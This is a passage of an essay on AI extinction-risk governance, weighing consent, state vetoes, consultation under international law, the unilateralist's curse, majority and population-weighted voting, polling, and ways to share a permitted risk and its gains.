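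### People who don't exist yet

Future people can't give consent, although they may have the most to lose. Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate that about 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, more than a million times the present population. If a project needed their consent, nobody would be allowed to create even a tiny risk of extinction. The same rule would also forbid building a city or storing nuclear waste, since people not yet born will have to live with the results.

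Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that appeals to the consent of future generations rest on a philosophical confusion. He concludes that informed consent gives no reason to restrict genetic changes that parents would pass on to their descendants. It is plausible that the consent of future people gives no reason to restrict AI risk either. A woman born in 2100 can't refuse anything in 2026, so a developer who imposes a risk on her that year hasn't ignored her refusal.

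The choice about AI will also affect who is born. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supposes that everyone now alive would risk death for a chance of immortality, while the people who would be born in a world without advanced AI would refuse. But he adds that offering the gamble to the second group makes little sense. Even a slight change in history alters when couples conceive, and so which children they have. The people who would refuse the gamble will therefore exist only if others refuse it for them. If AI succeeded, different people would exist, and they might be glad that someone had taken the risk.

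Decker concludes that people should prioritize the preferences of those alive now and therefore develop advanced AI. Neither claim is well supported. He has no evidence that everyone alive would accept the gamble, as a unanimity rule would require. Many living people also care what happens after they die. A grandmother may refuse a risk of extinction because she wants her family to continue, even if she expects to have no part in its future.

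Governments could appoint a trustee to use a veto on behalf of future people, but she would have to decide which future people to represent. She would always refuse if she represented those who would be born without AI, and always agree if she represented those who would be born after AI had succeeded. She could do better by asking how good and how likely each possible future is, but then she would be weighing interests rather than reporting anyone's consent.

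The lack of future people's consent therefore neither permits nor forbids a risky project. Their interests can still be a reason for a lower risk limit, because extinction would kill the 8.2 billion people now alive and prevent every later life. If some people survived a catastrophe, a child born afterwards into a ruined country would have a more familiar complaint. She couldn't have been asked for her consent, but she could reasonably say that the people who took the risk had paid too little attention to her.

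## Who may set the total: state vetoes, consultation and majority rule

Häggström would let a solid majority of the world's population decide whether to accept a risk of AI catastrophe. That would settle how much risk is allowed but not who may create it. A system of equal risk shares divides the total but doesn't determine who chooses it. In the village below the dam, the residents first agreed to allow 100 holes and then took one each. If a distant king had picked the number, each resident would have the same permit but no say in her chance of drowning.

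Several arrangements lie between giving everyone a veto and letting each developer decide alone. Governments could hold vetoes on behalf of their people or have a duty to consult one another, or states or individuals could vote.

### A French dam and a Spanish objection

In the 1950s France planned to dam Lake Lanoux, in the French Pyrenees, and use its water to generate electricity. The lake drains into the river Carol, which flows into Spain. France would divert the water to another river, then return the same amount to the Carol through a tunnel upstream of the Spanish users. Spain argued that France couldn't build anything without Spanish agreement, and the two countries went to arbitration.

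The Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), still a standard reference on cross-border projects, ruled that France did not need Spain's agreement to proceed. The tribunal reasoned that requiring it would give Spain a "right of veto" and let one state paralyse another's authority over its own territory. It would accept such a restriction only on clear and convincing evidence, and found none in the countries' border treaties or in general international law. France did have to negotiate in good faith. A state could face sanctions for breaking off talks without justification, delaying abnormally or systematically refusing to consider the other side's interests. The two countries dealt with the lake by treaty the following year, in the *Agreement between the government of the French Republic and the Spanish government* (1958).

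Under the border rules of 1866, Spain could already have a right to a definite share of the water without having a right to veto a French dam. One article divided spare water between the two countries in proportion to the land each could still irrigate, and another required notice of new works.

The case is a weak precedent in one respect for an AI project that might kill everyone. Spain never clearly alleged that the dam would create an abnormal risk, and the tribunal found that returning the water would leave Spanish users no worse off.

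But Spain also feared that France might one day cut off the water on purpose. The Arbitral Tribunal answered that technology had given states many new ways to break their promises, but that the danger of misuse had not so far made such technology subject to "the authorization of the States which may possibly be threatened". By 1957 that technology included the hydrogen bomb, so a government hosting AI developers could fairly cite this passage. The tribunal added that France was unlikely to dry up the Carol, because doing so would harm French farmland and invite reprisals. That is a reason to trust a neighbour not to attack, but it doesn't protect against accidents, and nobody could carry out reprisals after human extinction.

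### Notice, consultation and then permission

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and clarifies international law, completed its articles on *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* in 2001. The articles cover private projects as well as government ones. Their definition of risk includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which describes extinction risk well.

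Suppose a Californian company plans a training run that American officials think has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing human extinction. Under the articles, the United States would have to take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk. It would have to notify every country likely to be affected, which here means all of them, and send them the technical information behind its assessment. It couldn't authorise the run until they had replied or six months had passed. Any of them could then ask for consultations. If these failed, the United States could go ahead, provided it took the other countries' interests into account. The Commission explains that stopping the project at this point would give those countries a veto.

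The articles apply only to harm from an activity's physical consequences. An AI system that accidentally released a virus from a laboratory would probably qualify. A government's decision to attack with an AI weapon probably wouldn't. The Commission says that stored explosives may blow up by accident, but that stockpiling weapons doesn't by itself lead to their use. The articles also exclude harm from economic and social policies, so they might not cover an AI system that gradually weakened other countries' banks.

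The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023) writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly took note of them. The International Law Commission's web page of documents on the topic, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, lists no treaty based on them as of 2015.

### Why extinction strains these rules

The International Law Commission prefers prevention to compensation because compensation often can't restore what people had before an accident, a reason that applies most strongly to extinction.

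Under the articles, countries should also balance their interests by considering, among other things, how large the risk is, whether anyone could repair the harm, how important the project is, and whether something safer could replace it. A risk of extinction would weigh against an AI project because no one could repair the harm, and the project might also have a safer alternative. Another factor is the safety standards that the affected state applies to similar activities at home, which could help the developer because a country with no advanced AI industry may not have such standards. The Commission says that this factor isn't conclusive, and it would be strange if the farmer in Malawi had less protection because her country had never built anything so dangerous.

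Consultation without a veto works tolerably for dams partly because a state that ignores its neighbour may later have to answer for the damage, and will need that neighbour's cooperation on other matters. If an AI project causes extinction, neither consequence can follow.

The tribunal was also concerned about sovereignty, since a Spanish veto would have restricted France's authority over one lake. An AI catastrophe would end every government's authority over all its territory, so the usual presumption in favour of the state that wants to act is much weaker here. The law on dams therefore doesn't show that a state veto over extinction risk would be wrong, although existing law provides no such veto.

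State vetoes would also be more workable than individual ones, because there are only 193 UN members. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of refusing a project, all of them would agree about 14 percent of the time. At 5 percent, they would all agree only about once in 20,000 times. However, states would be deciding for people who might disagree with them. Malawi's government could accept a project in exchange for debt relief, and the farmer would face the danger whether or not she received any of the money.

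### The most optimistic developer decides

If countries and companies each decide for themselves, too many harmful projects will go ahead, even if everyone means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) give the example of twenty countries that could each cool the Earth by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen conclude that this would do more harm than good. The twentieth disagrees and starts spraying, which lowers the temperature for everybody.

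In their model, each of *N* actors estimates a project's value and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error. If *p* is the chance that one actor mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16 percent.

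| Actors who may each go ahead alone | Chance that the harmful project happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

No actor in the model is biased or selfish. The average estimate tends to be about right, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the true value when there are more actors.

AI developers don't fit the model exactly. They read much of the same research, so their errors overlap, which makes the problem smaller. They also stand to profit from going ahead, which may make all of them too optimistic.

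Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so. They might pool their evidence first, or each could set a higher bar for acting, knowing that her decision matters only if everyone else has said no. In one version of the model, the best bar is an estimated value of 0.54 when there are two actors and 1 when there are four. The actors could also leave the decision to a group, to the law or even to the tallest person among them. Although choosing by height is arbitrary, with five actors it would cut the chance of a harmful launch from 58 to 16 percent.

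A reply on LessWrong, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that the paper concedes that the historical record doesn't support its principle. People who acted without society's permission have often done a great deal of good. That is a serious objection to a general rule of conformity, but it has less force against a rule limited to extinction risks. The historical record couldn't include a case in which a lone actor destroyed humanity, because no one would have survived to record it.

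### Vetoes cause the opposite mistake

The same problem arises in reverse when any one person can stop a project. Bostrom and colleagues retell a Norse myth in which the god Baldr may return from the dead if everything weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he stays dead.

Suppose five countries must decide on projects that are either harmful (value −1) or beneficial (value +1), and each country has a 16 percent chance of misjudging a project of either kind. If their errors are independent, the number of approvals required has the following effects.

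| Approvals needed out of five | Harmful project goes ahead | Beneficial project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

If harmful and beneficial projects are equally common, and launching a harmful one is as bad as wrongly blocking a beneficial one, the countries should require three approvals. But extinction is permanent, whereas the countries can reconsider a project they wrongly blocked, though people it would have saved may die in the meantime. On these figures, four approvals become the best rule once a harmful launch is about five times as bad as a wrongly blocked project, and unanimity becomes best at about 150 times.

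Extinction may well be more than 150 times as bad as a delay, which would make a veto the best rule here, but only because there are so few countries. If all 193 UN members voted and a project needed approval from two-thirds of them, each kind of mistake would happen less than once in ten million times, whereas giving every state a veto would block almost every beneficial project. With many independent voters, requiring a large majority is almost as safe as requiring unanimity and blocks far fewer beneficial projects.

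How well a vote on AI risk protects people depends heavily on whether the votes are independent. If 193 governments all relied on one mistaken safety report, their approval would be no better evidence of safety than a single government's. The vote would protect people much better if several groups of assessors worked separately and from different evidence.

### The case for democratic control

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise much research on existential risk, including Bostrom's, for relying on values that few people hold. They argue that "Choosing which risks to take must be a democratic endeavour".

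They first argue that human survival is a communal project, so anyone excluding some people's views from it needs a compelling reason. Experts may agree that extinction would be bad and still disagree about which dangers are worth accepting for which future. Some people think slower technological progress threatens humanity's potential, while others think faster progress does.

They also think democratic decisions are more accurate. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers does better than a less diverse group whose members are individually more accurate. The political theorist Hélène Landemore builds on this to argue that inclusive democracies should make better choices than a few wise rulers would.

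Cremer and Kemp's last reason is that democracy limits harm, because voters are unlikely to tolerate a danger that could kill many of them. They point out that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended extensive action. They propose that such assemblies discuss policies on existential risk and then seek approval from a wider group of ordinary citizens, who "will be the ones who will bear this risk".

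The last reason applies especially well to extinction, because no voter can shift the danger onto others. The evidence for it is less convincing, because it comes mainly from single countries dealing with harms that leave survivors, who can vote out a government that failed them. The argument from accuracy also requires people to make different mistakes, which is less likely when almost everyone learns about AI from the same companies and news reports.

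Cremer and Kemp would probably accept that voters sometimes misjudge risk. They mention the common complaint that citizens are too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Such caution would be a smaller fault in a decision about extinction, but still a fault if it kept safe medicines from people who needed them.

They also warn that governments use frightening threats to justify emergency powers and then keep them. The US president alone can launch a nuclear attack, a power that arose from fear of sudden nuclear war. Anyone enforcing an AI risk limit would need powers to inspect data centres and shut down projects, and could abuse them. People would therefore need continuing control over whoever enforced the limit, as well as a vote to set it.

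Cremer and Kemp's argument doesn't require equal shares of risk, because everyone could have a right to help choose which risks to take without having a right to create some of the risk.

### What happens if nobody agrees

The effect of a veto depends on what developers may do until everyone agrees. Suppose five countries want different limits on the yearly risk of AI catastrophe: zero, 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000, 1 percent and 10 percent. If developers may create no risk until all five consent, the country that wants zero can keep the limit there. If developers may do as they like until all five accept a limit, the country that wants 10 percent can block anything lower. Under majority voting, 1 in 10,000 would win, because three of the five would prefer it to any higher limit and three would prefer it to any lower one.

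At present, countries that want an international limit have to persuade the least cautious, because a treaty normally binds only the states that join it. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, would reverse this. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The first condition protects people against a badly informed majority, and the second against experts who would accept more danger than the public would. Neither condition requires unanimity. But the statement didn't define "broad" or "strong", or say how small the remaining risk would have to be, so two people could both sign it and want very different limits.

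### The Security Council in September 2026

The UN Security Council has the kind of veto that protects the least cautious states. A binding decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, France, Britain and Russia) can block it. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to stop the Council from limiting AI, but not to stop an AI project.

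On 23 September 2026, France convened a UN Security Council meeting that Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, describes as the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Britain had convened the Council's first meeting on AI in 2023. According to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, China said that year that AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people.

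By 2026 the American government openly opposed global control of AI. The day before the meeting, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. The United States would therefore presumably veto a binding limit, however many other countries wanted one.

The heads of American AI companies were more willing to share the decision. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that the most important choices belong to democratic processes and accountable governments, not to "labs in San Francisco alone". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that no member of the Council could contain the danger alone. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that the race is the product of "choices made by the companies themselves".

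The United States and China have moved somewhat closer to the older law on notice. Before the two presidents met that week, their governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on 25 September. The channel is useful, but it covers only incidents that have already begun, whereas the 2001 articles require notice to every country at risk before a government authorises a dangerous project.

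A vote in the UN General Assembly would avoid the vetoes of the Security Council's permanent members, though the Assembly generally can't bind states on such matters. It would also give people very unequal say. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The 97 least populous members form a majority of states but have less than a tenth of the world's people. If voting is meant to give everyone exposed to the risk an equal say, each state's votes should be proportional to its population, as carbon shares are on the equal per-capita view.

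### Asking people how much risk they would accept

Polls could show what a worldwide vote might decide, but the usual questions don't measure how much risk people would accept. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in autumn 2025, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. Respondents may also differ on what counts as proof, since one might accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 and another only 1 in a billion. And Americans, who may gain more from AI than most people, are only about 4 percent of those exposed to an extinction risk.

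A more useful poll would ask people in many countries for the highest yearly chance of extinction they would accept in exchange for stated benefits. The pollsters could vary the benefits at random to see how much they affected the answers. They would also have to help people judge very small chances, perhaps by comparing them with the chance of dying on the road, since Harrison and North doubted that most people have any intuitive sense of a one-in-a-million chance. Cremer and Kemp note that answers to survey questions on extinction depend heavily on framing, so the pollsters should test several wordings.

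How they combine the answers matters just as much. If five people gave the same limits as the five countries above, the average would be 2.2 percent a year, even though three of the five wanted 1 in 10,000 or less. A single reckless answer can raise an average enormously. The median, here 1 in 10,000, is much closer to what a majority would choose.

Even a good poll would record what people think before they have heard the arguments, which is a reason to combine polling with Cremer and Kemp's citizens' assemblies, where a smaller group could question experts and then vote. The assembly would be better informed, but the poll would be more representative. If their results differed widely, governments would have good reason to keep the lower limit while they found out why.

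### After a fair vote

If a fair process set a limit above zero, governments could divide it into equal permissions, but they could also run a single project together, give all the permission to the safest developer, or let a few people create the risk while everyone shares the gains.

These arrangements can turn out very differently in the village. Drilling one hole each left every villager 500 coins worse off. But one resident might be an unusually careful driller, whose holes are each a fifth as likely to burst the dam. If she drilled all 100, each villager would want 200 coins to accept the danger instead of 1,000. The table does not include her wages.

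| Arrangement | Silver for each villager | Payment she would want for the danger | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone drills one hole | 500 | 1,000 | −500 |
| The careful driller drills all and keeps the silver | 0 for the other 99 | 200 | −200 for the other 99 |
| The careful driller drills all and everyone shares the silver | 500 | 200 | +300 |
| The careful driller drills all and 51 voters share the silver | about 980 or 0 | 200 | about +780 or −200 |

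Everyone is better off when only the careful driller drills and they all share the silver equally than when they all drill. They lose their equal permission to endanger one another, but they seem to have little reason to want it.

The last row shows why an equal say isn't enough either. If a project needs only a majority, 51 villagers can vote to take the silver and leave the other 49 with only the danger. In a world vote, rich countries could join with a few populous ones to approve a project whose medicines the farmer in Malawi would never receive. A right to an equal share of the gains would prevent this. It would also make the vote a better test of the project, since nobody could vote to accept the danger in order to get her group more than its share of the silver.

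Giving the permission to the safest AI developer would be harder than choosing a driller. The difference in risk between two companies might be smaller than the error in either estimate, and each would try to look safer than it was. The winner could also become extremely powerful. Its government would have reason to favour it in the assessment, so other countries would want assessors of their own.

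A joint project would reduce these conflicts, because no country's company would win. It would also end the race among its members, which matters a great deal if competition makes everyone work faster. And it could avoid the unilateralist's curse by launching a system only when, say, four of five member governments approved. But outsiders might have no comparable system to check the project's claims against, and its members would control something the rest of the world couldn't. Cremer and Kemp's warning about emergency powers applies to a joint project at least as much as to a national one.

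Governments can divide profits equally, but other gains are harder to divide. A cure for malaria is worth more in Malawi than in California, and a diagnostic system is of little use without electricity. People might therefore need equal access to some benefits and money in place of others. Equal gains might not satisfy someone who voted against the risk, but at least she would not be endangered solely for other people's profit.

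Under equal permissions, no official has to pick a winner, as one would for a joint project or a single chosen developer. Countries with equal shares per person could sell them to several developers, and those developers could watch one another. Shares could also give people some influence over the total, if anyone who objected could retire their share instead of selling it. If 60 percent of people retired theirs, the permitted risk would fall by 60 percent, whereas the losing side in a majority vote would have no effect on it. But poor people would find it much harder than rich people to turn down money for their shares, so the limit would depend partly on who could afford to object. A secret ballot would give rich and poor people the same influence, and no one would have to give up money to use it.
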